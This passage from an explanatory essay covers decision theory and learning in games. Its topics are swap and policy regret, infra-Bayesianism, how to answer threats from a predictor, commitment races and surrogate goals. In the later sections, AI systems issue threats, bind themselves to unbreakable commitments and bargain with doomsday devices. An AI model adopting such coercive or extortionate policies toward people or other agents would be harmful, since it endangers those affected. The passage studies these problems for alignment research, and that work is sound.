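| Opponent plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
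| Opponent plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent can gain only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If the opponent commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the opponent loses 2. If the opponent plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whatever the learner plays. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Suppose the learner always picks the action with the highest total so far, and ties are broken in the opponent's favor. The opponent plays Top for 100 rounds and then Bottom for 100.

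| Rounds | Opponent | Learner | Learner earns | Left would earn | Mid would earn | Right would earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Top | Left | 10 | 10 | −100 | 0 |
| 101–110 | Bottom | Left | −10 | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| 111–200 | Bottom | Right | 0 | −90 | 90 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0 | −90 | 0 | 0 |

The opponent earns nothing for the first 110 rounds and 2 in each of the last 90, for a total of 180. That is an average of 0.9 a round, compared with a Stackelberg value of 0. Mid is the learner's best action throughout the second half, but its total payoff starts that half 100 points behind Right's and catches up only at the end.

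No single action would have earned the learner more than 0 in total, so its external regret is 0. But in the 90 rounds when it played Right, Mid would have earned 90 more, so its swap regret is 90.

Multiplicative weights changes its choices more gradually, but over a long game it does nearly the same. Deng and colleagues call a rule "mean-based" if it seldom picks an action whose total payoff so far is well below the best action's. Several of the most common no-regret rules are mean-based. They prove that the opponent can average almost 1 a round against any mean-based rule in a long enough version of this game. The opponent doesn't need to predict any particular draw, so keeping the draws secret doesn't help the learner.

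The harm can be much greater in other games. Hartline describes a 2018 result by Mark Braverman and colleagues in which a seller facing a buyer with a mean-based bidding rule can take everything the buyer stood to gain from trading. That is more than the seller could earn with any fixed price.

### Why low swap regret protects the learner

Deng and colleagues also prove that a no-swap-regret learner prevents this. If V is the opponent's Stackelberg value, its total over T rounds is at most VT plus a term that grows more slowly than T. Hartline's version of the proof has four steps:

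1. Sort the rounds into groups by the learner's action, so that all the rounds with Right are together.
2. Work out how often the opponent made each move within a group. If the learner's action was a best reply to those frequencies, the opponent averaged at most V in that group, because it could have committed to the same frequencies in advance and got the same reply.
3. If the action fell short of the best reply by r a round, the opponent may have averaged more than V, but no more than V + C × r, where C is a constant that depends on the game.
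4. Averaged over all the groups, the opponent therefore earned at most V + C × (swap regret per round), which approaches V as swap regret per round goes to zero.

In the game above, C is 2. The learner's swap regret was 90 over 200 rounds, or 0.45 a round, so the opponent could have earned at most 0.9 a round, which is what it earned.

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret rule into a no-swap-regret one. The learner runs a separate copy of the rule for each action, and each copy keeps its own payoff totals, weighting each round by the probability the learner gave that copy's action. When the learner above switches to Right, the copy for Right has almost nothing in its totals, so Mid's higher payoffs soon put Mid ahead.

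The copies may make different recommendations, so the learner chooses probabilities that make it follow each copy exactly as often as it plays that copy's action. Suppose there are two actions, and copy 1 recommends action 1 with probability 0.7 while copy 2 recommends it with probability 0.6. If the learner follows copy 1 with probability 2/3 and copy 2 with probability 1/3, it plays action 1 with probability 2/3 × 0.7 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 2/3, and action 2 with probability 1/3.

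Low swap regret is also necessary to hold an opponent close to its Stackelberg value. In *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove that if a rule can be made to incur swap regret R over T rounds, there is a game in which an opponent can earn R/2 more than T times its Stackelberg value. In that game, the opponent's payoff is half of what the learner would gain from the best substitution. In the example, the opponent gets 0.5 when it plays Bottom against Right, −0.5 when it plays Top against Right, and 0 otherwise. Repeating the same 200 rounds earns it 90 × 0.5 = 45, half the swap regret. If the opponent had to commit first, the learner would choose Right only when no substitute was better, so the opponent could expect at most 0.

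The converse shows only that some opponent could exploit the learner, and the actual opponent may not want to. A learner with only two actions is safe with any no-regret rule, because its swap regret can't exceed the sum of its regrets for the two actions.

### Slow convergence and harder games

In a game with a large C, even a small regret is dangerous. In an example of Hartline's, the opponent gets 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, the learner gets 0.01 if the opponent plays Up and it plays Right, and all other payoffs are 0. The opponent's Stackelberg value is 0, because the learner's best reply to Up is Right. But a learner that plays Left against Up loses only 0.01 a round and gives the opponent 1, so C is 100. If the learner must also allow for payoffs up to 1, Hartline's general bound for two actions guarantees a swap regret of 0.01 only after about 55,000 rounds. Because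 the learner's own loss is so small, it may mind only if it cares what the opponent does with its winnings.

Having many actions also slows the learner down. In *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (2023), Peng and Rubinstein note that every earlier method needed more rounds than there were actions. With n actions, their method brings swap regret below ε in about (log n / ε)^(O(1/ε)) rounds. This is far fewer than earlier methods needed when n is huge and ε is moderate, but it grows exponentially as ε shrinks. They prove that no rule can avoid this kind of growth, and *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (2023) gives a similar lower bound.

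Private information creates a different problem. Suppose a buyer is sometimes keen and sometimes not, and only she knows which. Mansour and colleagues show that an opponent can still exploit her if she runs a separate no-swap-regret rule for each mood. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a substitution. A buyer who buys half the time in either mood might be mixing "always buy" with "never buy", or "buy only when keen" with "buy only when not keen". Substituting for plans in one mixture can give a different result from substituting for plans in the other.

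*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) solves this with "profile swap regret". This measure splits the average play of both sides into pairs of strategies, one for the learner and one for the opponent, and takes the learner's gain from playing the best reply in each pair. The regret is the smallest gain that any such split gives. Keeping it low is necessary and sufficient for protection in two-player games with private information or several moves in sequence. The paper gives an efficient rule that limits the opponent's extra gain over T rounds to the order of √(dT), where d measures the size of the game. Calculating the regret from a record of play is NP-hard, meaning that no fast method is known or expected, even though the rule can keep it low efficiently.

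*Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) reports that no rule can guarantee low swap regret when players have limited budgets, as bidders in advertising auctions do. It also gives another kind of rule that still protects the learner.

When several learners face one opponent, the opponent may be able to manipulate the group even if each learner has low swap regret. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) consider sellers whose pricing programs all deal with the owner of an online marketplace, and look for rules under which the owner gains nothing by changing strategy over time. Sellers who could share secret random numbers could act as one player, but competitors may distrust each other or be forbidden to share information. The researchers give rules that protect sellers who don't share, provided that all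 of them follow the rules. Each seller has to compute a Nash equilibrium every round, which can take impractically long in large games, and they prove that no fast method exists under a standard assumption about computation.

### When being manipulable helps

Low swap regret isn't always best for the learner. In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) cite work on contracts in which an employer and a worker both do better if the worker learns by a manipulable rule. But they also show that no rule does at least as well as a no-swap-regret rule against opponents with every possible set of payoffs and better against some of them. In some games, another rule beats multiplicative weights in this way.

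A small change to the game above shows how this can happen. Suppose the learner gets an extra 1 whenever the opponent plays Bottom, which doesn't affect the learner's best reply, and the opponent gets an extra 0.05 when it plays Top against Left. The opponent's best commitment is now to play Top every time, which earns it 0.05 a round and earns the learner 0.1. If the opponent instead plays Top for 100 rounds and then Bottom for 100 against the learner that follows the totals, it averages 0.925 and the learner averages 0.5. The opponent would have had no reason to play Bottom against a learner that couldn't be manipulated.

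### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorems limit the opponent's gain but not the learner's loss. In Conitzer's game, Row's commitment to a mixture cut Column's payoff from 1 to 0.51. Row can do the same to a no-swap-regret Column by playing that mixture every round. The guarantee still holds, because Row gets no more than its Stackelberg value. Switching to another no-regret rule wouldn't help Column. Deng and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an opponent can get as close as it likes to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner.

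The guarantees also don't cover a single choice. A buyer who meets the seller of the Adversarial Offer only once has no past play to learn from.

### Opponents that react

Both kinds of regret compare what the learner earned with what it could have earned against the same moves by the opponent. But an adaptive opponent would have moved differently if the learner had. Suppose Newcomb's predictor plays every day and fills the opaque box only if the player took one box the day before. A player who always takes one box has an external regret of $1,000 a day, because taking both would have paid that much more with the boxes as they were. Always taking both leaves no external regret but earns $999,000 a day less.

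Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose measuring policy regret instead. Let u_t(a_1, …, a_t) be the payoff in round t after the learner has played a_1 to a_t. Then

policy regret = max over a of Σ u_t(a, …, a) − Σ u_t(a_1, …, a_t)

The first sum is what the learner would have earned by always playing *a*, with the opponent reacting to that choice. Policy regret is about $999,000 a day for a player who always takes both boxes and practically zero for one who always takes one box.

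No rule can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Suppose the learner opens with Left with probability p, and an opponent that sees Left gives every action a loss of 1 in every later round. The learner's expected loss over T rounds is about pT, but it would have lost nothing with any other opening. Its external regret is still zero, because all its actions are equally bad after the first move. The learner can't protect itself by avoiding Left, since another opponent might punish a different opening.

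Low policy regret is possible if the opponent remembers only the last m rounds. Arora and colleagues have the learner repeat each action for a batch of rounds longer than m. After the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent reacts only to the current action, so the batch's average payoff shows roughly what that action would earn if the learner always used it. With a fixed list of actions, policy regret over T rounds grows in proportion to T^(2/3), so reducing the average regret tenfold takes a thousand times as many rounds. The same reduction in ordinary regret takes only a hundred times as many, because ordinary regret grows with √T.

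A learner sometimes has to choose between reducing external regret and reducing policy regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the learner gets 0 if its previous two actions differed. If they matched, it gets 1/2 for repeating the action and 1 for changing it. Always playing the same action earns 1/2 a round, the most the learner can get in the long run. But its external regret is also 1/2 a round, because changing would have paid 1 each time. Any learner that eliminates this external regret ends up earning almost nothing.

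The same paper shows that the conflict disappears if both sides use no-regret rules that react only slightly to the last few rounds, but a superior predictor has no reason to limit itself to such rules. Comparing the learner with a single repeated action may also be too narrow, and *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) extends the comparison to strategies that respond to the history of play.

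### Planning for the worst of many worlds

An agent could also try to work out what it faces and plan accordingly. A Bayesian agent does this with a prior, a list of hypotheses with a probability for each. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy explains why this fails when the world contains the agent or anything more complex. An agent has to compute with all its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent, and none can fully describe a superior predictor.

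Kosoy's alternative, infra-Bayesianism, uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa give the example "every other bit is a 0", which leaves the remaining bits unspecified. Each hypothesis is the set of all environments that fit its description. The agent scores each policy by its lowest expected payoff across these environments and chooses the policy with the highest score. Diffractor and Vanessa call whatever picks the worst environment "Murphy".

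Suppose an agent sees 100 binary digits one at a time. Before each digit, it may bet $1 at even odds on 0 or 1, or sit out. Every second digit is 0, and a superior predictor chooses the other 50 after forecasting the agent's bet. An infra-Bayesian agent that has learned the pattern bets on 0 for every second digit and sits out the rest, because in the worst case it would lose any other bet. It wins $50 without modelling the predictor.

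By comparison, a Bayesian agent might know the same pattern but have only hypotheses that treat the other 50 digits as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. Whenever one digit has come up more often, the agent bets on it, and the predictor supplies the other. The count is then even, so the agent sits out the next toss, which puts one digit ahead again. The agent loses all 25 of these bets and finishes with $25, but it concludes that the coin is nearly fair and that it has been unlucky.

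An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't have to know the pattern in advance, because it can start with several partial hypotheses and learn which ones hold. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves, for one class of repeated choices, that the agent's total shortfall after N rounds grows roughly with √N, so its average shortfall per round approaches zero. This shortfall is measured against a modest standard. As *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) explains for a closely related setting, the learner competes only with what the true hypothesis guarantees in the worst case, which is easier than competing with the best choice in hindsight.

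### Remembering what might have happened

An agent that plans for the worst case can contradict its own plan when it gets new evidence. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments but doesn't know which. In COPY, it gets a reward of 1 if it names the side showing. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

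| Policy | Average in COPY | Average in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the side showing | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Always saying "tails" is the better plan. But once the coin has landed heads, each answer gives a reward of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so an agent that considers only what can still happen has no reason to stick to the plan. An infra-Bayesian agent also records the average reward it would have received from tails, which is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Adding these amounts makes "tails" the better answer again, so the agent follows the policy that looked best at the start, as a UDT agent would.

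### Predictors as part of the worst case

Murphy picks the environment after looking at the agent's policy, and Diffractor and Vanessa use this to represent predictors. They include one environment for each forecast the predictor might have made, and add a rule that if the agent ever does something other than what was forecast, it goes to "Nirvana" and receives an infinite reward. Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so it never picks an environment with a wrong forecast. In Newcomb's problem, the payoffs become:

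| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Agent takes both | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An infra-Bayesian agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses a later version of infra-Bayesianism, in which a wrong forecast counts as a logical contradiction instead of earning a reward. It shows that the agent refuses to pay in XOR blackmail because a policy of refusing loses less on average.

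An infra-Bayesian agent, like a follower of UDT, also pays in counterfactual mugging, where a perfect predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Followers of CDT and EDT who see heads keep their $100. The infra-Bayesian agent pays because a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average.

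The method fails in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to take one box on seeing the money there. Even if the agent would take one box, Murphy can pick an environment where the predictor forecasts the opposite. The box is then empty, so the agent can never prove the forecast wrong. Murphy can do this whatever the agent's policy is, so the agent sees no benefit in being willing to leave the thousand behind. If the box had even a small chance of being full after an unfavourable forecast, the agent could contradict the forecast and reach Nirvana, so Murphy would have to avoid that environment.

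Nirvana with an infinite reward also requires deterministic policies. An agent that wants to randomize must therefore use a coin in its environment, and its hypotheses can allow for the coin being biased or for a predictor that can see how it lands. The agent can then count the toss as protection only to the extent that it has reason to trust the coin.

### The price of caution

An infra-Bayesian agent gives up gains that its hypotheses don't guarantee. Suppose no predictor chose the other 50 digits in the betting example, and each came up 1 with probability 0.9. Betting on 1 each time would earn $40 on average. An agent whose only hypothesis is "every second digit is 0" would never place those bets, however many 1s it saw. To profit from the 1s, it also needs a hypothesis that describes them, but a predictor could produce 1s to make that hypothesis look correct before betting against it.

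The agent's ranking of policies also depends on how it groups possible environments into hypotheses. If a single hypothesis includes an environment in which the predictor ruins the agent whatever it does, that environment is always the worst case, so every policy looks equally bad. If ruin is a separate hypothesis with its own probability, it reduces the value of all policies in the same way and doesn't affect which is best.

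How much computing power these decision rules need is less clear. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* leaves open when its method, or any other with a similar guarantee, can run efficiently. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* presents working agents, but only for small problems with finitely many possibilities.

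## Answering threats from a predictor

An agent that randomises in secret or keeps its swap regret low can limit what a predictor wins from it in a game. But a predictor that can do damage may also demand payment for not doing it. Unlike the sender of the termite letter in XOR blackmail, who had no power over the termites, a threatener controls the harm. A threatener usually loses something by making a threat and more by carrying it out, so one that can predict its target will threaten only if it expects the target to give in. How the target would respond therefore affects whether anyone threatens it.

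### A threat with numbers

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a researcher who has the source code of a wealthy trading program and can predict what it will do. She has written a virus that would crash the market and cost her and the program $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and only a $100 million payment from the program will stop it.

If the program follows causal decision theory (CDT) and finds that the researcher has already released the virus, it pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If she had foreseen a refusal, she would not have released it.

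Suppose that releasing the virus costs her $10 million and that she cares only about her average gain. If the program pays with probability q, her average gain in millions of dollars is

100q − 150(1 − q) − 10 = 250q − 160

This is positive only if q is more than 0.64. The program could therefore pay 63% of the time and the threat still wouldn't be worth making. The table compares this policy with always paying and never paying.

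| Program's policy | Average loss if she threatens only for profit | Average loss if she threatens regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $100 million | $100 million |
| Never pay | $0 | $150 million |
| Pay 63% of the time | $0 | $118.5 million |

In *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Mikhail Samin recommends giving in just rarely enough to make threats unprofitable, an idea he takes from Yudkowsky. This policy deters threats as well as always refusing does, and the target loses less when someone makes one anyway.

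Samin illustrates it with a one-round ultimatum game over $10, where a rejected offer again leaves both players with nothing. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* explains that a follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) would accept an offer of $1, because once the offer has arrived, rejecting it would only be bad news. A proposer who can predict this offers $1. Samin's responder accepts $1 with probability just under 5/9 and $4 with probability just under 5/6. The proposer averages slightly less than $5 with either offer, and would get more by offering an even split. If the proposer honestly thinks $4 is fair, the two still reach a deal about five times in six.

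This policy works only if the threatener can't predict its random draws. If the researcher could, she would release the virus only when the program was going to pay, and the program would lose an average of $63 million. The program also needs a good estimate of her costs. If the crash would really cost her only $50 million, she would profit whenever q was above 0.4. A program that paid 63% of the time would then face the threat every time and lose $118.5 million on average. Samin advises a target that knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs never to give in.

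Haggling adds a problem, because a proposer who can offer $1 and then raise the offer to $5 after a rejection averages about $7. Samin would reject every opening offer from such a proposer and randomise only over the final one. But a proposer may also raise an offer after learning something new, and as a reader pointed out to Samin, the responder can't always tell this from a bargaining tactic.

### When refusal becomes costly

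Some threateners don't respond to incentives. *Credible Threats* (2025) reports an experiment in which people punished others at their own expense more often after communicating a threat. Its explanation is that people who make a threat expect to get more, so they are angrier when the other person defies them. A threatener may also want a reputation. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of mafia members who gain respect by carrying out threats, though its author expects that doing so usually harms the threatener's reputation more than it helps.

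Suppose a fraction u of the people who might threaten the program would do so whether or not they expected it to pay. A program that never pays loses an average of $150 million × u per potential threatener, while one that always pays loses $100 million to each. Never paying therefore loses more than always paying once u exceeds two thirds. Paying 63% of the time loses more than always paying once u exceeds about 84%. These figures assume that the number of potential threateners is fixed, which favours paying, because a target known to pay will attract more of them.

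Prediction errors also hurt refusers. Suppose nine programs in ten always pay, the rest never do, and the researcher misreads one program in ten. Half the programs she takes for refusers are really payers, which is below the 64% threshold, so she leaves them alone. Refusers then face the virus only when she mistakes them for payers, and they lose an average of $15 million, compared with $90 million for payers.

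If the researcher misreads more than about 16.5% of programs, however, over 64% of the programs she takes for refusers are really payers, and she profits by threatening every program. Each refuser then loses $150 million and each payer $100 million. A refuser surrounded by payers therefore benefits from a predictor accurate enough to tell it apart from them. Refusers can also protect each other. If more than 36% of programs refused, a researcher who couldn't distinguish them from payers would lose money on average by making threats, so she would make none.

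### Refusal as a policy

Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends refusing because refusal was the better policy before the virus appeared. Soares and Fallenstein show how a simple version of UDT reaches this answer when the researcher predicts perfectly. The program ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: no threat, a threat it pays, and a threat it refuses. It then looks for a policy that it can prove leads to the best outcome. Paying fails this test because the researcher would foresee the payment and release the virus. If the program would refuse, her model of it would refuse too, and she would never release the virus. The program therefore finds a proof for refusing and adopts that policy.

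A CDT follower would also choose to refuse if it could bind itself before the researcher obtained its code. Soares and Fallenstein therefore consider "retro blackmail", in which the program can modify itself only after she has copied the code but before she decides whether to release the virus. A CDT follower reasons that changing itself now won't change what the copy does. If the copy's behaviour leads her to release the virus, the program would rather be free to pay, so it declines to change. It might even spend up to $49 million to stop someone from making it a refuser, since refusing would cost $50 million more than paying. The researcher sees this reasoning in the copy and releases the virus. A UDT follower treats the copy's decision as its own, so it commits to refusing and expects her to foresee this.

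A program that follows this policy has to distinguish threats from other warnings. A homeowner who ignored "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house" as a threat would lose the house. One of Samin's readers suggests asking whether the other side would end up worse off by carrying out the warning than by never giving it. Repossession gets the bank its money back, so the bank is only announcing what it would do anyway. The researcher's warning is a threat by this test, because the virus costs her $150 million and she releases it only in the hope of payment.

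Another reader asks about a boulder rolling towards a car. Any sensible driver swerves, which gives other agents a reason to make themselves look like boulders. They could also send a subordinate who has no power to negotiate, as companies do when they have angry customers deal with staff who can't give refunds. Samin replies that a UDT driver swerves for natural boulders, but not for boulders that someone sent because they expected the driver to swerve. To follow this rule, the driver has to know where the boulder came from, and a superior predictor may be able to hide that. The rule is also informal. One reader asks for a version of the theory from which these answers would follow mathematically, and another recalls Yudkowsky calling that an open problem.

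### Why the threatener can't commit first

The researcher could also adopt a policy and stick to it. This table shows each side's result in millions of dollars, with hers first.

| | Program pays if threatened | Program refuses |
|---|---|---|
| She threatens regardless | 90, −100 | −160, −150 |
| She threatens only if she expects payment | 90, −100 | 0, 0 |

The program should pay if it assumes that she will threaten it regardless, and she should not threaten it if she assumes that it will refuse. Each wants the other to be the one who treats the opposing policy as fixed.

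Defenders of refusal answer that the threatener would commit to threatening only because she expects targets to give in to committed threateners, so a program that refuses them too removes her reason to commit. In a reply to Samin, a researcher from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems, objected that the same argument works in reverse. The program commits to refusing only because it expects threateners to back down, so a threatener that never backs down removes the program's reason to commit.

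Some other difference between targets and threateners would have to break the tie. Targets have a common interest in discouraging threats and might cooperate on it, but the same researcher thinks other differences could favour threateners. So UDT doesn't rule out the threatener committing first. It recommends refusal in the researcher's case because, by assumption, she adjusts to the program rather than the program to her.

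### When better prediction loses

Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise both get nothing. One player is human, and the other is a UDT agent that can simulate the human completely.

The human doesn't know how UDT works but has heard that it predicts very well. "If I write 9," the human thinks, "it will foresee that and write 1." So the human writes 9. The agent can get $1 by writing 1 and nothing by writing more, so it writes 1.

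The human wins because the agent takes the 9 as given and adapts to it. Writing 9 would have been reckless against an opponent that couldn't foresee it. The agent could follow Samin's rule and write 1 with a probability just under 5/9, so that the human averages less than $5. This would help against a human who foresaw the rule and wrote 5 instead. But this human knows only the agent's reputation and would still write 9, so the agent's average would fall from $1 to about 56 cents.

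The version of Newcomb's problem with a predictor simpler than the player, known as "Agent simulates predictor", shows a similar weakness. The player can simulate the predictor from start to finish, but if it does this, it loses the million:

1. The player runs the simulation and learns what the predictor has forecast.
2. Taking both boxes now pays $1,000 more whatever the forecast was, so the player takes both.
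3. The predictor can't simulate the player in full, but it can follow this short argument, so it forecasts two boxes and leaves the opaque box empty.

The player gets $1,000. It would have done better to decide early to take one box, using an argument short enough for the predictor to follow, and to stick to that decision whatever it learned later. Nesov's trick for keeping a player from learning the forecast too soon serves the same purpose.

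The trouble can come from a difference in axioms rather than in computing power. In a formal version, both sides search for proofs. The side with the weaker axioms can search for as long as it likes, while the other considers only proofs up to a certain length. If the player uses the standard axioms of set theory and the predictor only those of arithmetic, the player can prove that everything the predictor proves is true. It can therefore prove that if it takes one box, that box will be full, so it takes one box and gets $1 million. If they exchange axioms, the player can no longer prove that the predictor is reliable. It finds no proof that one-boxing pays $1 million, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. It loses despite having unlimited time because it can work out the forecast but can't prove that the forecast depends on its choice.

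### Commitment races

If each side benefits from settling on a policy before learning the other's, both have a reason to hurry. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) examines what happens when they do. Kokotajlo considers "consequentialists", agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Kokotajlo writes that such agents are both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to any credible threat unless they worry about their reputation.

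In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who sees the other throw their steering wheel out of the window has to swerve. The outcome depends on whether a driver commits before learning, or working out, what the other has done, not on who commits first by the clock. Just thinking about an opponent can therefore be a disadvantage, since a driver who works out that the other is committed will swerve.

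The result is worst if both drivers throw out their steering wheels before either looks at the other. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies severely but define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution would give as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

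Suppose A and B have $100 to divide, and B can't use more than $50. The Nash solution gives each $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A two thirds of $100 and B two thirds of $50, or about $67 and $33. If each has committed to the standard that gives it more, A demands $67 and B demands $50. Their demands total $117, and each regards the other as a bully that it must punish.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who see this coming may choose bad commitments, because the pressure to be early pushes them to commit before they have thought enough to choose well. Serious threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among people, but they may be less rare among AIs, which could make unbreakable commitments by rewriting their own code, may be harder to retaliate against, and may care less about their reputations. Kokotajlo describes a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold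 her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and asks how that would have gone if she had been able to bind herself to it. Kokotajlo thinks commitment races might be a big problem, but isn't certain.

### Why updatelessness doesn't end the race

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Martín Soto argues that being updateless could lead superintelligent agents into commitment races, although some people expect it to make the problem disappear. In a game of Chicken, a driver can watch the other driver and go straight only if they swerve. This avoids every crash, but an opponent who knows about it will go straight and win every time. A driver who commits to going straight can't be exploited this way, but can no longer avoid a crash if the opponent does the same. Soto thinks agents face this trade-off with every piece of information, including facts they could work out for themselves,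 such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even.

In a game of Chicken that Samin uses, the appeal of committing early depends heavily on a driver's initial beliefs. Going straight while the other driver swerves is worth 5, swerving while the other goes straight is worth −1, and a crash is worth −100 to each. If the drivers toss a coin to decide who swerves, each averages 2. A driver who thinks the other will swerve with probability d expects 5d − 100(1 − d) from committing to go straight, which is better than the coin toss if d is more than about 97%. If each driver is 98% sure that the other will notice the commitment and swerve, committing looks best to both, and they crash. Under Samin's rule, a driver who faces such a commitment swerves with a probability just under 97%, so that committing has a lower expected payoff than the coin toss. The rule can't help a driver who has already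 made an irreversible commitment to go straight.

Soto argues that an agent can't avoid manipulation by learning everything and then deciding which information to use, because an opponent can also influence that decision if it depends on everything the agent has learned. If the decision doesn't depend on any of it, the agent might as well not have learned it.

In a comment on Soto's essay, Yudkowsky objects that a UDT follower never needs to avoid information, because it responds to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but says the earlier self still has to decide from its initial beliefs which actions should depend on which information, and agents with different initial beliefs may choose policies that clash.

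Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem. An agent finds it easier to turn the solar system into computers as it gets smarter, but not to beat a copy of itself at Go, because the copy gets smarter too. Soto thinks bargaining is more like playing the copy, and puts the chance that most superintelligences will coordinate easily at under 50%. Agents might notice early that certain kinds of thinking are safe, which gives some reason for hope.

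### Committing before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argues by contrast that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) has no real need to hurry. An agent only has to commit before it simulates the other side, so it can put off the simulation and think for as long as it likes. If both sides do this, neither can gain by moving first, and each has a reason to demand only what the other is likely to leave for it.

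They might still ask for slightly too much, so the post adds a rule to limit the damage. Suppose two sides are dividing a pie and each commits to taking 51%. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%. It then destroys a further half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each side's final share x satisfies

x = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − x)

which gives 47%. An overlap of two points has cost each side three points compared with an even split. The extra punishment is there to discourage greed. Without it, a side could demand 70% in case the other turned out to want only 30%, and lose nothing if it was wrong.

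The rule is much harsher when the demands overlap more. If both sides demand D%, each gets (200 − 3D)%. Two demands of 60% leave each side with 20%, and two demands of two thirds leave them with nothing. The author expects superintelligent agents to guess each other's demands well enough to avoid such losses.

Within days the author had become less confident. One problem was that an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately while trying to think about something else, though the author at first still gave the solution a 75% chance of working. A later problem, which the author calls a "potentially fatal flaw", is that an agent could gain by adding an exception to its commitment and yielding to anyone who committed without knowing about the exception. The exception can't encourage those agents to commit, because they don't know about it. But if agents generally add it, those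 that commit blindly to a large demand will win, and the race starts again. The author now defends only the narrower claim that the punishment rule can stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that can't agree on what is fair may still be able to make their disagreements less destructive. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) introduced the term "safe Pareto improvement" for a change to how agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The usual method is to reduce the damage a failed negotiation would do while the agents keep bargaining as if the damage had not been reduced.

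The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018) proposes one defense against threats, the surrogate goal. An agent that fears threats adds a new, otherwise meaningless goal to those it already has, so that threateners will target the new goal instead of the old ones.

Suppose the trading program has misjudged the researcher's costs and pays 70% of the time, so her threat is profitable. It now changes its goals so that it ranks her building a certain useless monument as slightly worse than the market crash. The monument would cost her $140 million and do the program no other harm. If the program is as likely to pay to prevent the monument as to stop the virus, these are the average results.

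| | She threatens to release the virus | She threatens to build the monument |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's gain | $15 million | $18 million |
| Program's loss by its original goals | $115 million | $70 million |

She prefers to threaten the monument because that threat costs her $10 million less when the program refuses. The program still pays as often as before, but its refusals no longer lead to a crash. If the program had been committed to refusing and she could have predicted this accurately, she would have made no threat and the surrogate goal would have made no difference.

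The program must really care about the monument. If it knew that the monument was harmless and paid only 40% of the time, threatening to build it would lose her $54 million on average, so she would go back to the virus threat. She will also use the virus threat if the program does change its goals but she takes this for a trick. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that the program is then no worse off than before, because it still cares about its original goals and responds to the threat as it always would have.

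Renegotiation works without changing anyone's goals. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 research agenda, two AI systems are negotiating over the values of their successor. A demands a 50% share, while B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Each can keep its demand but add a clause committing it to fight for control without the device if the demands clash. The clause applies only if the other system has added one too. If the device would leave both with nothing and an ordinary fight is worth a 20% share to each, both gain 20 percentage points, and neither has to lower its demand or accept the other's idea of fairness. They could also agree to simulate the fight and honour the result.

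### What could stop agents from using them

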